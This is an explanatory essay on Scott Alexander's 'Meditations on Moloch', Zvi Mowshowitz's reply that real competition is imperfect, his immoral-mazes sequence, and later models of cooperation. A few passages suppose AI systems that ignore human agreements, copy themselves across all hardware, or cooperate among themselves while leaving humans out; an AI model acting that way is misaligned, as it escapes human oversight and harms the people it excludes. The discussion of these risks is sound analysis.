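# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Moloch Hasn't Won" and the case against fatalism about competition

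## Scott Alexander's argument that competition destroys other values

In July 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in "Meditations on Moloch" that if competition is intense enough and lasts long enough, people end up giving up everything they value besides winning. The essay was widely read in the rationalist community, a loose circle of writers around the online forum LessWrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger in that circle, replied in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that competition has mostly not had this effect. His reply opens Immoral Mazes, a sequence that ran from December 2019 to February 2020, with a summary that May. The sequence is mainly about "immoral mazes", his term for large organisations whose managers must give up everything else to compete for advancement, but he dealt with Alexander's larger claim first.

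Moloch was an ancient god of child sacrifice. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch stands for a civilisation of prisons, armies and money. Alexander argued that nobody keeps this system going, even though everyone hates it. Each person responds sensibly to what the others are doing, and together they produce something none of them wanted. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, he explained that picturing the system as an agent highlights how little it resembles one.

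LessWrong's reference page *Moloch* (2023) describes the idea in game theory terms as a bad Nash equilibrium, in which no one can do better by changing course alone, though everyone would gain if all changed together. Alexander calls this a multipolar trap. Each competitor gains by sacrificing a shared value, so all of them do, and none ends up ahead.

The smallest trap of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to explain it to an audience of psychologists.

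### A thousand fish farms

Alexander came to see an example with a thousand players as the core of his case. It comes from a critique of libertarianism that he later reposted, Slate Star Codex's *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017).

A thousand identical fish farms, each with its own owner, share one lake. In clean water, each would earn $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1 a month. When all thousand pollute, each loses $1,000 a month and earns nothing. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

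Now one owner, Steve, gets tired of paying and disconnects his filter. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999. Everyone else earns $699.

Steve has a selfish reason to turn off his filter no matter how many other owners use theirs. Suppose *k* other farms run without filters. Steve earns 700 − *k* dollars with his filter on. With it off, there are *k* + 1 polluters, and he earns 1,000 − (*k* + 1), or 999 − *k*, dollars. Turning it off therefore earns him $299 more for every possible *k*.

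| Farms without filters | Each farm with a filter earns | Each farm without one earns | Whole lake earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 | $700 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Each owner who disconnects a filter saves $300, but the thousand farms together lose $1,000 from the added pollution, a net loss of $700. Once 400 owners have disconnected, even they earn less than when all the filters were on, yet none of them can gain by reconnecting alone. The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma: a lone defector earns $999, each owner earns $700 if all cooperate and nothing if all defect, and the last owner with a filter loses $299. The trap exists whenever running a filter costs more than the damage a farm does to itself ($1) and less than the damage it does to the whole lake ($1,000).

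In Alexander's story, Steve foresees this and proposes a Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who then earns $999 a month while the signatories earn $699, and one by one they start copying him. The pact fails because a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs. A penalty of more than $299 a month would make keeping the filter more profitable than dropping it, so Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. Splitting the lake into private plots would not help, since the waste drifts across the boundaries.

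Alexander answered the objection that real owners would honour the pact anyway by pointing to the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada. Fishermen there heard the warnings and worried about them, but none wanted to fish less while competitors took what was left. The collapse is good evidence that people can fall into such traps even when they see them coming, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. Alexander's story about the owners also leaves out anything they might do to one another month after month, which matters a good deal in repeated games.

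An owner who hates polluting can keep the filter on out of principle and accept a lower income. With 400 neighbours polluting, that owner still clears $300 and stays in business. Once more than 700 have disconnected their filters, the farm loses money every month and will eventually close. The margin that lets it hold out until then is slack, meaning spare resources or freedom that let someone survive without acting in the most competitive way.

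Mowshowitz himself defined slack, in an earlier post, as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. A later essay, *Another look at slack*, defends that wording by separating constraints that merely exist from those that affect what a person does. A law against sleeping under bridges also applies to the rich, but does not bind them because they have houses. Money and having somewhere else to go can both be slack in this sense.

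### The general argument

Alexander ran through fourteen examples, from arms races to cancer, to show a common structure:

1. Several agents compete for some X, such as profit, offspring, votes or territory.
2. One of them finds a way to get more X by giving up some other value, Y.
3. Those who give up Y gain ground. Those who keep it lose ground, and under intense enough competition they go bankrupt, starve or lose office.
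4. Everyone still in the game has now given up Y, so nobody has an advantage any more. Y is gone all the same.
5. Someone finds the next Y.

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz summarised Alexander's reasoning more concisely than Alexander had. Anything people value uses resources, even if only time and attention. A process that pushes hard for some goal X and gives no weight to a value Y will therefore take resources away from Y by default. Y is safe only if someone deliberately pushes for it too, or if it happens to help with X. The harder the push for X, the fewer other values survive. If a good life needs many different things at once, losing even one of them could ruin it.

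Step 3 can work in two ways. On the lake, owners see their neighbours' profits and change their minds. In Alexander's rat example, a value disappears because the rats that hold it leave fewer descendants. A few rats arrive on an island full of food, live at leisure and make art. They breed until the population reaches ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time finding food. Slightly fewer of its members die each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. This second mechanism makes the argument hard to answer by appealing to good character, since a population can lose a value even if everyone who held it stayed loyal to it.

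In the market version, a clothing manufacturer would like to pay his workers more. If he does, he has to raise his prices, his customers go to a cheaper rival, and he goes bankrupt. His rivals may also want to pay more and be unable to for the same reason. The story fits best under perfect competition, the textbook market with many buyers and sellers, identical goods, full information, and free entry and exit, where price falls to the cost of production. That cost includes what the owner could have earned doing something else, so owners do not starve, but they have nothing to spare for a purpose their customers will not pay for.

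Alexander said only that the competition must be "sufficiently intense", and he set apart four of his fourteen examples as not intense enough: education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress. In those four, people waste effort and fail to fix things everyone knows are broken, but nothing reduces them to subsistence. Mowshowitz took the other ten to be claims about perfect competition, and his reply that real competition is imperfect depends on that reading.

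### Four restraints, and what technology does to them

Alexander knew that the world is not an island of starving rats. He gave four reasons why not.

One limit on competition is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it eat as much as they like, until enough others arrive and multiply. Alexander thought humanity was living through a similar period, which he called the "dream time", borrowing the economist Robin Hanson's term. Wealth has grown faster than population, so people can spend effort on music or philosophy without losing their livelihoods to someone who doesn't.

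Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who withheld food and sleep to save money would get less work out of his slaves, so even an owner with no conscience has a reason not to withhold too much. Similarly, a sect that wants as many children as possible still has to wait nine months for each.

The third restraint is that some competitions reward good things. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee Americans want to drink and offer terms Ethiopians will accept. Politicians have to please voters. Alexander credited these incentives with much of the success of capitalist democracies, but he thought them fragile, because the plantation serves customers and workers only as far as its profits require. It will use a pesticide that raises yields and makes customers ill if they won't know why they are ill. If five workers compete for every job, wages fall. A rare bird whose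 habitat lies under the plantation has no protection if neither workers nor customers care about it.

The last of the four is coordination, which for Alexander means an agreement plus some way to enforce it. Governments coordinate people this way, and so do students who shun cheats. It is the only one of the four he called a good reason for hope, but he acknowledged that the people who run coordinating institutions are themselves competing for jobs and votes. He gave some credit to the argument that an absolute monarch escapes this problem by having won every competition, though he granted that you might get Stalin. The argument is weaker than he allowed, since a monarch has to keep generals and officials loyal and can lose them to a rival. Enforcement can also hold a bad arrangement in place. Alexander imagined a country where everyone takes electric shocks for eight hours a day because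 everyone expects the others to kill anyone who refuses.

Alexander does not expect these restraints to last, because new technology creates new options, some of which let people trade a value for an advantage. Stimulants and tracking devices remove limits that once made cruelty unprofitable. A robot that picks coffee more cheaply than a person removes the plantation owner's reason to care what workers want, and if machines displace enough workers, many people stop mattering as customers too. Surplus disappears once someone can make new competitors quickly. Human populations grow slowly, but digital minds could copy themselves until they had filled all the available hardware, which would leave everyone in the same position as the rats on the island.

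*Another look at slack* makes the same point briefly. Removing a constraint can leave people with less slack, because they can now compete by sacrificing what the constraint had protected, and soon they have to. The weak point in Alexander's argument is the word "some". Technology also produces options that serve both profit and human welfare, as the filter did on the lake by making a $700 profit possible where there had been none. Alexander's forecast holds only if the harmful trades win out in the long run. He made that plausible for the extreme case, in which technology can do nearly anything, but his argument establishes much less about the next few decades.

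He argued that technology could weaken coordination too. The internet helps people organise, but untraceable sales make some rules impossible to enforce, and an AI much more capable than all humans together could ignore whatever they agreed on.

### What Alexander concluded, and what readers took from him

The essay still ends in hope. Alexander wrote that the opposite of a trap is a garden, and that a garden needs a gardener. He thought a small walled garden would fail because competitors outside would eventually overwhelm it or force it to become like them. He therefore hoped for a single power that shared human values and was strong enough to end the competition everywhere, probably a superintelligent AI. He recognised that an AI with the wrong goal would destroy those values as thoroughly as any race to the bottom.

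Alexander named the threatened values Elua, after a gentle god of art, love and community in the Kushiel novels who by rights should have lost long ago. He predicted ruin unless people made an extraordinary effort to prevent it, and he wanted them to make that effort.

Many readers accepted Alexander's forecast that competition destroys other values but ignored the condition he attached to it. Mowshowitz described the resulting attitude, Moloch fatalism, as the belief that people must make any sacrifice that brings a competitive advantage, because otherwise someone else will. His example is a comment by a LessWrong user, Raymond, about a king with five districts and twenty competent managers who trust one another. The king could put four managers in each district and govern well, or he could send ten or fifteen of them to conquer more land and leave his subjects worse governed. Raymond called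 the second option an acceptable sacrifice for the king, since an empire that made it would outcompete one that refused.

The comment treats a long-run tendency as a present fact and a possible advantage as a decisive one. Alexander had said nearly the opposite about the present, which he thought was unusually safe. But the fatalists' reading has some basis in what he wrote. In the pesticide passage, which Mowshowitz quotes as an example of the same gloom, Alexander wrote that "of course" the customers' values lose out as soon as selling to them differs even slightly from serving them. He did not estimate how often plantations actually poison their customers.

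Mowshowitz also complained that Alexander's essay is nearly all about Moloch, with only a few lines near the end about Elua, who in Mowshowitz's view has been winning for all of human history. Alexander wrote in those lines that no one knows exactly how Elua is still here, and Mowshowitz set out to find an explanation.

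## Mowshowitz's reply that real competition is imperfect

Mowshowitz accepted what Alexander said about the extreme case. In *Perfect Competition*, the post that followed *Moloch Hasn't Won*, he argued in three steps:

1. Perfect competition destroys every value except the one people are competing over.
2. Plenty of other value still exists.
3. So real competition is not perfect.

Mowshowitz called the first step mathematically true. But if producers under perfect competition have nothing to spare, that shows only that they lose their freedom. To conclude that *all* value is lost, he also needed his premise that losing one essential value ruins the rest. When readers pressed him, he said that rejecting this premise would be reasonable.

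The conclusion is easy to accept, since economists already treat perfect competition as an idealisation. But it establishes little on its own, because a market could fall slightly short of perfect competition and still wipe out nearly everything its producers cared about. The case against fatalism depends on how far short real markets fall and whether they will stay that far short.

Mowshowitz began by answering Alexander's examples one at a time. He wrote that poisons do not keep turning up in coffee, that most communities get most people to contribute, and that employers often pay more than the minimum wage. Arms races should push military budgets ever higher, yet most countries spend a reasonable share of their economy on defence, and the United States has long complained that Europe and Japan spend too little. He largely conceded the example of Congress, though he said he could imagine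 much worse Congresses.

These are one-line observations without figures. They are enough to refute the claim that every competition ends in ruin, but they don't show how close any of these cases came to it. The military example is also weaker than it looks, since Europe and Japan can spend less partly because American forces protect them.

### Apple cider and butter

In *Imperfect Competition* (2019), Mowshowitz used a farmers' market as his main example of imperfect competition and listed the ways it differs from the textbook model of perfect competition. He had already chosen the example when he searched Google for a case of perfect competition and found that the top result was a farmers' market.

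Cider varies from stall to stall and from one batch to the next. Shoppers have to taste it to find out which is better, so they become loyal to growers they trust and pay more than they would at a supermarket. The growers don't know what shoppers would pay either. Mowshowitz thought they were quite bad at maximising profit, and he was glad, because he expected anyone good at that to make worse food. A farmer who loves extra sharp cheddar will make it even if something else would earn more, and he has no boss to fire him for it. Some customers pay extra because they like him or want to support local farms. Rivals from further away also have to pay for a longer drive.

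Supermarkets are closer to the textbook model of perfect competition, since they often sell identical goods. But Mowshowitz found the same package of Kerrygold butter for $3.19 at Trader Joe's, $3.79 at a Whole Foods one block west, and about $4.49 at Westside Market, two blocks south. If shoppers knew every price and could travel for free, nobody would pay the highest, which is 41% above the lowest. But people buy a whole basket at once, and few will carry their bags to a second shop to save $1.30. The shops sell some items below cost to draw people in, then charge more for items like butter, where customers notice the price less.

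The butter example shows that shops have some freedom to set prices. It doesn't show that they have money to spare, since a shop may lose on its bargains whatever it gains on butter, and Mowshowitz called supermarkets a rough business. The farmers are better evidence, because they visibly use their freedom to make things they care about. But he also noted that most food markets used to be like theirs and that supermarkets have largely replaced them. He could imagine that cheaper transport and better information would one day bring supermarkets much closer to textbook perfect competition. In food, then, the protection from competition has shrunk over time, much as Alexander would have predicted.

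Imperfect competition can also be unpleasant. Many car buyers dread dealers' tricks so much that they knowingly give up hundreds or even thousands of dollars to make the process less painful. Mowshowitz argued that dealers could be much worse. Salesmen will do whatever it takes when they are about to miss a monthly target, but most hold back the rest of the time, because they dislike pressuring people and it loses them business later. Under perfect competition, they could not hold back and stay in business.

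### Collapse, replacement and exit

Differentiated goods and the difficulty of getting information help explain why values survive, but not why things improve. Mowshowitz explained improvement as a result of collapse. When competition gets so harsh that nobody can think beyond the short term, people stop raising children, maintaining infrastructure and defending shared norms. The society then has no reserves, so it collapses at the next shock, and the survivors start again with more slack. Companies collapse too, but bankruptcy does less harm. A company that has stopped doing anything useful fails, and a better one replaces it. Mowshowitz used this cycle to explain why most large, visible institutions seem to be getting worse at any given moment while life in general gets better.

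At the end of the sequence, Mowshowitz added two more protections against ruinous competition. People can leave places where competition has become ruinous for places where it hasn't. They also keep managing to coordinate, even when game theory implies that it makes no sense.

One reader pointed out a problem with relying on shocks, which is that slack helps in a crisis only if people can use it to respond. Stored grain is useful in a famine, but free time for painting isn't, and people may permanently give up painting to get through a temporary emergency. Shocks therefore favour reserves, which are only some of the things Alexander wanted to save. Mowshowitz did not call collapse a good solution either. He preferred the modern version, in which companies fail instead of societies, and he worried that governments were now preventing even that by rescuing companies they considered too big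 to fail.

He also thought that expecting perfect competition helps to create it. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a fixed number of times. In the last round neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since they know this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Similarly, a manufacturer who is sure his rivals will eventually cut wages to the minimum might cut his workers' wages now, which would force the rivals to respond. This is plausible, but the reasoning in the repeated game depends on everyone knowing which round is the last, and companies rarely know that. Mowshowitz gave no example of a market in which this had happened.

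### Super-perfect competition

In a perfectly competitive market, a producer who can't break even can leave. Mowshowitz used the term "super-perfect competition" for markets that are otherwise close to perfectly competitive but lack free entry and exit, so producers lose money and can't leave. On a scale where monopoly is 0 and perfect competition is 1, these markets score above 1.

In the dollar auction, one of Alexander's examples, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the runner-up also has to pay their bid. Suppose you have bid 95 cents and your rival has bid a dollar. If you stop, you lose 95 cents. If you bid $1.05 and win, you lose only 5 cents. But then your rival faces the same choice, and the bidding can go far beyond a dollar.

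Mowshowitz's real-world examples were ride-hailing apps and, at times in the past, airlines. Companies paid to enter these markets because they expected competition to ease and profits to follow, but too many had the same idea. These companies were too optimistic about future competition, so the examples don't support his claim that pessimism about it causes the damage.

### Immoral mazes

Mowshowitz thought the same thing happens to managers inside some large companies. His main source was *Moral Mazes*, a 1988 book by the sociologist Robert Jackall. Jackall (2009) explained in *Moral Mazes Redux* that the book draws on intensive fieldwork in the 1980s among upper-middle-level managers at several corporations. Mowshowitz changed "moral" to "immoral" because he thought these managers had come to treat immorality as a virtue, rather than struggling to tell right from wrong.

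Too many managers compete for too few promotions, and their superiors assume that everyone above a certain level is equally capable. One executive told Jackall that differences in ability hardly matter at that level, and that people in authority promote those they like. A manager whom everyone considers interchangeable can't get away with being eccentric the way a farmer with outstanding cheese can. Managers therefore compete through visible sacrifice and office politics. Jackall found that higher-level managers in all the corporations he studied commonly spent twelve to fourteen hours a day at the office. According to Mowshowitz, ambitious managers also end up choosing their friends, hobbies and even spouses to help them get ahead. Anyone who seems to care about something else looks like a bad ally. Those who win promotion then reward people like themselves, and face another contest at the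 next level.

Mowshowitz suspected that self-interest was only part of the explanation. He gave the name "Moloch's Army" to people who have come to see sacrificing everything of value as good in itself, and who help others with the same attitude into power. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* he wrote that Moloch usually wins locally through them. He argued that giving up slack is almost never more efficient, and that people do it so that others will notice. He acknowledged that he hadn't justified any of this. At the end of the sequence he still couldn't explain it without "sounding crazy", and two years later he said he owed readers the explanation.

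If Mowshowitz is right, Alexander's rats are a poor model for offices, because managers gain approval from their sacrifices without getting better at anything useful. But he didn't say how to tell a true believer from an ambitious manager pretending to be one.

Most of Mowshowitz's remedies are meant to restore the protections that mazes lack. His *Mazes Sequence Summary* advises people in a maze to quit if they can, even for lower pay. It advises those who can't to try to stop caring about promotion, or to take bold risks to get it. For society, he suggests ending corporate subsidies, reforming regulation and health care, and perhaps breaking up large companies.

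In *Protecting Large Projects Against Mazedom*, Mowshowitz advised organisations to stay small, have as few levels of hierarchy as possible and spin off anything that can run by itself. Managers should share in the results of their decisions and stay responsible for an area long enough to face the consequences. He warned against promoting people for meeting numerical targets, since they learn to manipulate the numbers. He thought that even a well-run organisation only delays its decline, so people must periodically start again.

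His most ambitious proposal was aimed at a funder with several hundred million dollars or more. *Create a Full Alternative Stack* described a community whose members would give up outside funding and stop trying to impress outsiders. In return, they would get lasting financial security as long as they kept doing honest and useful work. His model for funding individuals was the MacArthur grant, then worth $625,000, but he thought a person would need about ten times as much over a lifetime. He recognised that the money would attract frauds and that judging whether people are "doing the right thing" gets harder as a project grows. A funder would also have to judge merit without fixed measures, which he thought large companies fail to do.

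### Value and monopoly profit

Brendan Long, commenting on *Imperfect Competition*, thought the whole argument rested on a confusion. He said Mowshowitz used "value" to mean something like monopoly profit, then puzzled over why good things still exist when competition destroys value. If competition forces farmers to sell food at cost, people still get the food.

Long also reworked Alexander's clothing factory example by having the workers own the factory. They still can't raise their own pay, even though no boss is exploiting them. Under perfect competition they could switch to any other business without effort, so if they stay, there must be nothing better to switch to. In that case they are poor because their whole world produces so little. Long argued that the real world escaped similar poverty by producing more rather than by competing less.

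Mowshowitz replied that he was talking about some kinds of value and production that enough market efficiency would eliminate, not about profit. He added that he had introduced the concept of super-perfect competition because switching jobs or industries isn't free.

Long was right that competition gives buyers what they will pay for, and Mowshowitz says too little about how much of human welfare that covers. But competition doesn't protect things no buyer will pay for, such as the cheesemaker's favourite cheddar or the rare bird under Alexander's coffee plantation. Whether people lose much from competition depends on how many of the things they value have no buyer.

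Other commenters objected to the claim in *Perfect Competition* that wages would fall to bare subsistence if every market were perfectly competitive. Perfect competition only drives *economic* profit to zero, which means that people earn no more than they could elsewhere, and that could be a lot. For wages to fall to subsistence, workers must also be extremely abundant. That would happen if people had more children whenever they had money to spare, but for two centuries richer people have generally had fewer. Mowshowitz answered that he was describing an entire static world, not a single market, and that the standard models leave out his assumptions.

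The commenters had found a real gap. Competition among producers isn't enough to recreate the conditions on the rats' island. The competitors also have to multiply, as Alexander imagined digital minds doing.

Mowshowitz later said he had presented the competition posts badly. At the end of the sequence, he wrote that if he were starting over he would look for a completely different approach, because the economic terms had confused people and the objection he wanted to answer turned out to be weaker than he expected. He still stood by what he had written. His argument about mazes doesn't need most of the material on competition. *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, a sympathetic restatement, keeps only the idea that each added layer of middle management makes an organisation more deceptive and less connected to its original goals.

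### Whether managers are trapped, and how many

Because super-perfect competition requires a barrier to exit, a commenter asked why managers don't leave if mazes are so miserable. Mowshowitz answered that managers have built their lives around the job, have changed themselves to fit it, and often have no idea how to do useful work anywhere else.

The commenter replied that most of these are not barriers to leaving. Past investment is gone whether a manager stays or goes. Friends at work, like the salary, are a reason to want to stay. The only true barriers are the pain managers have trained themselves to feel about leaving and the income they lose while looking for work, and the second applies to almost any job. On this account, managers are competing in the ordinary way for a prize they want. The commenter had the stronger argument, and Mowshowitz's own advice to quit supports it, since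 he told managers that leaving was easier than they thought. Managers could still be miserable without being trapped in his technical sense.

Another commenter argued that restaurants compete fiercely with each other and are rarely mazes, while very profitable technology companies can survive a lot of internal politics. Mowshowitz said he had never proposed less competition between companies, and that the problem was competition between managers inside them. But this complicates his view of slack, because a company's spare resources can protect its employees' other values or sustain the contest that destroys them.

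Several readers with experience of large companies said the description didn't match what they knew. One said his father, a middle manager at a Fortune 500 company, refused to relocate because his family objected and was later promoted anyway. Another had spent fifteen years at a huge retail and technology company and had seen only milder versions. Others said it did match, including the husband of a senior manager at a large non-profit. Mowshowitz also corrected an error that readers caught. He had written that one company in Jackall's book had at least 25 levels of management, which would take about 33 million employees even if each manager had only two subordinates. The 25 levels were job grades.

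Mowshowitz answered the sceptics by pointing out that his readers were not a random sample. People who enjoy his kind of writing tend to avoid mazes, and people who think an author is wrong are more likely to comment. Those points are fair, but he also argued that people inside a maze instinctively fail to notice it, and that anyone completely absorbed by one would never read a book-length sequence about it. If we accept those claims too, hardly any reader's testimony could count against him. He acknowledged that he had no studies, only Jackall's book, his own experience and conversations with others. That evidence is enough to show that mazes exist, but not how common they are.

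Mowshowitz also believed that mazes had spread. *Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes* gives reasons to doubt this. Since the mid-twentieth century, people have become less likely to spend a career at one company, start-ups have flourished, and independent musicians have come to depend less on large record labels. By Mowshowitz's own account, these changes should have made mazes less common.

### What survival so far says about the long run

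Mowshowitz did not think human values had survived by chance. "If someone has consistently good luck, it ain't luck," he wrote. Those values have survived thousands of years of war, famine and trade, which is strong evidence against Moloch fatalism.

This record of survival is weaker evidence about the distant future. We can see the values that survived but not those that disappeared without a record, so the past probably looks safer than it was. A long record of survival is also a good guide only while the conditions that made it possible last. Distance and ignorance protect the farmers' market, and technology reduces both. Mowshowitz similarly recognised that shocks might stop in a more advanced and static future, which would make competition much more dangerous. He called this a huge problem but outside the scope of his argument, and he made a separate exception for advanced AI.

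His summary in May 2020 was more pessimistic than the title *Moloch Hasn't Won* suggests. He wrote that competition will eventually destroy everything of value unless people use the opportunity technological progress has given them to stop it. Alexander had reached much the same conclusion in 2014.

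## Whether cooperation and good values can survive selection

Mowshowitz's reply to Alexander depends on markets staying imperfect. Other critics looked for protections that might hold even where competition is fierce. José Luis Ricón made one of the earliest attempts in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, an essay on his blog Nintil, apparently written around the end of 2015. He argued that Alexander's traps arise among people who are entirely selfish and meet only once. Real people deal with each other repeatedly, and Ricón thought that assuming they are 95% selfish, rather than 100%, would mostly solve the problem.

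### Fish farms that meet every month

Alexander's fish farms are a good test of both claims. Each of the thousand owners earns $700 a month if they all run filters and nothing if none do. If only one owner stops running a filter, that owner earns $999.

Suppose the owners agree that if anyone disconnects a filter, all the others will disconnect theirs the next month and never reconnect them. Let *d* be the weight an owner gives to next month's income relative to this month's. An owner who keeps filtering can expect

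700 + 700*d* + 700*d*² + … = 700/(1 − *d*).

An owner who disconnects gets $999 once and nothing after that. Filtering earns at least as much if 700/(1 − *d*) is at least 999, so *d* must be at least 299/999, or about 0.30. An owner would disconnect only if they preferred 30 cents today to a dollar next month.

Cooperation also depends on someone noticing the defection. One unfiltered farm costs each neighbour $1 a month, too little to show up in a farm's accounts, so the owners would need inspections. These could be slow, because for an owner with *d* = 0.99, cheating pays only if it goes undetected for about ten years.

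The bigger problem is that to carry out the threat, the other owners would each have to give up their remaining $699 a month to punish Steve for costing them $1. They all share the same water, so they can't punish him alone, and at least 300 of them would have to disconnect before he earned less than the $700 he started with. The threat could work if everyone believed it, because each owner would disconnect if they were sure that everyone else would. But Steve knows that the owners would have every reason to meet and agree not to punish him.

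The threat is also easy to trigger by accident. Suppose each filter has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down in any month, and nobody can tell a breakdown from cheating. The chance that cooperation ends in the first month is then 0.2% with two farms and 63% with a thousand.

Making the owners slightly less selfish doesn't save the lake either. Running a filter costs an owner a net $299 a month and saves the other 999 owners $1 each. If he cares about their money 5% as much as his own, which is one way to read "95% selfish", he values that saving at about $50. He would have to care about their money roughly 30% as much as his own to run the filter voluntarily. Caring 5% as much does lower the penalty needed to make him run it, from $299 to about $249.

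Ricón's own solution to the fish-farm problem relies mainly on a contract that takes effect only if all thousand owners sign. A court then fines anyone who disconnects their filter. Unlike under the Filter Pact, Mike gains nothing by staying out, because without his signature there is no deal and he earns nothing. He could still refuse to sign unless the others pay him, and since they also earn nothing without a deal, he could demand nearly all of their $700. Ricón saw this problem and left the courts to decide whether Mike had a right to pollute.

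Ricón's court serves much the same purpose as Alexander's King of the Lake. Ricón answered that enforcement doesn't require a government, since even pirates and prison gangs have kept rules without one. A reader replied with the example of Port Lameron Harbour, a real fishery where local fishers claim eleven miles of coast and actively defend it against outsiders, which is still coercion even if no state is involved.

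The two writers therefore disagree less than Ricón's title suggests. Both want enforced agreements, but Ricón thinks people can usually arrange them without a single supreme power. He cited research that found no race to the bottom in industrial emissions, though he acknowledged some evidence of one in labour protections. He did not answer Alexander's fears about a hostile superintelligence or about competition among digital minds that can copy themselves.

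### When cooperators spread

Ricón thought Alexander was wrong to compare markets to evolution, because people can see a trap coming and change course. Jonah Wilberg thinks the comparison is the heart of Alexander's essay. In *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, he argued that to refute Alexander, critics who point to all the cooperation in the world must show that it doesn't depend on a temporary surplus. He noted that the most convincing examples may be modern, from a period when people have been burning through fossil fuels.

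Wilberg modelled Alexander's argument as a large population in which each individual either always cooperates or always defects. Individuals meet in random pairs, play a prisoner's dilemma, and leave offspring in proportion to their winnings. If *x* is the share of cooperators, it changes at the rate

*x*(1 − *x*)(*cooperators' average payoff* − *defectors' average payoff*).

Defectors do better against either type of opponent, so the last bracket is always negative, and the cooperators' share falls towards zero from any starting point below 100%. In this model, persuading more people to cooperate only delays the decline, even if it raises the cooperators' share from 20% to 90%.

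In two follow-up posts, from December 2025 and February 2026, Wilberg asked what would have to change for cooperators to win. One possibility is that the same pairs keep meeting. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* that they play again, and that cooperators use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A population of tit-for-tat players can hold off defectors if

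*w* > (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*),

where *T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* is the payoff when both cooperate and *P* is the payoff when both defect. Putting in the fish farms' $999, $700 and $0 gives 0.30 again, because the calculation is the same. But this only protects cooperators who are already common. A single tit-for-tat player surrounded by defectors loses the first round with each of them and never makes up the loss.

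Cooperators can spread from small numbers only if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. If cooperating costs *c* and gives a partner a benefit *b*, cooperation spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the probability that a cooperator is paired with a cooperator minus the probability that a defector is. When the benefit is five times the cost, *r* has to exceed 0.2. Family ties, reputations and the freedom to leave bad partners can all raise *r*. This gives some support to Mowshowitz's claim that people protect their values by leaving places where competition has become ruinous.

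Location can have the same effect. In one standard model, individuals interact only with their neighbours on a network, and successful strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour. Cooperation does well if *b*/*c* is greater than the number of neighbours each individual has. A benefit of five times the cost is enough with four neighbours but not with six. Cooperators form clusters, and those in the middle rarely meet a defector.

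These protections don't help much on the lake, where all the farms share the same water. Owners who run filters can't keep the clean water to themselves, so Steve benefits however carefully they choose their friends. Wilberg accepted that the protections are weaker when a whole group shares a benefit. Trade between pairs of people is therefore much safer from Alexander's traps than a fishery or the climate, where someone usually has to impose penalties.

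### Slack as a way to find better designs

Alexander softened his position in "Studies on Slack" (May 2020), arguing that some protection from competition can produce fitter results than total competition.

His first example is a planet of eyeless animals. A working eye has three parts, each of which takes a series of rare mutations, and the parts are useless until an animal has all three. Each part also makes the animal need 1% more food, so an animal born with only the first part is less fit than its neighbours. If competition is so fierce that the least fit always die, that animal dies before it can pass the part on, and eyes never evolve.

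Now suppose life is easier, and luck matters more than a 1% difference in appetite. Some animals with the first part survive and have young. After many generations, one of their descendants happens to acquire the second part, and much later another acquires the third. That animal can see, which would never have happened under total competition. Its descendants outcompete the other animals even after competition becomes fierce again.

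Slack and selection can also operate at different levels. A LessWrong post, *Moloch and multi-level selection*, imagines a war between selfish Spartans and altruistic Athenians. Selfish individuals do best inside Sparta, but its generals can't agree on a battle plan and the tribe dies. Athens then goes a thousand years without selecting for strong, competitive individuals, until the Macedonians conquer it. Competition between groups can therefore favor restraint within them, but it also works against a group that has become too gentle to defend itself.

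This corrects the idea that giving up slack always brings an advantage, but it offers less hope for the things Alexander wanted to save. The animals' eyes survive because they eventually help the animals compete. If a painter's free time never leads to anything useful, the argument gives no reason to expect a competitive world to preserve it.

### Whether competition produced human values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge went further in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk he gave in December 2025 about a future with many competing AI systems. He argued that competition created much of what people value. Humans evolved under harsh competition for food and mates, he said, so if such competition destroyed all values, we wouldn't have any.

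Groups that cooperate can beat individuals who fight one another, and Millidge thought affection and friendship evolved because they help people form such groups. Anger helps groups last by making people punish cheats. Play and curiosity are ways of learning. In his view, cultures then turned these drives into ideas like justice and duty, which they could teach to children. He thought slack, by contrast, mostly produces random drift, and that people wouldn't value most of the results.

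Millidge listed conditions for this to happen. Agents need roughly equal power, or the strongest can ignore everyone else. They must be able to gain from working together, communicate well, and remember who cheated them. Cheating also has to remain possible, because many human values exist to prevent it. Finally, agents must be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them. People follow rules like "do not steal" partly because working out every case is too hard, and a mind that could do so might cooperate just as often without valuing honesty at all.

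He acknowledged that AI systems might not meet these conditions. Some could become far more powerful than others, or merge instead of trading. His argument is therefore limited, since a change in technology could remove the conditions that once made kindness useful.

In the comments, one reader agreed that slack doesn't reliably produce goodness but said that competition does no better, since no natural force systematically produces it. Millidge mostly agreed. He said he meant only that competition *can* produce goodness and did so in the human case, and he added that cooperation among AI systems might not include humans. Another reader observed that people learned to be kind to others of similar power, but that their treatment of other animals is less encouraging.

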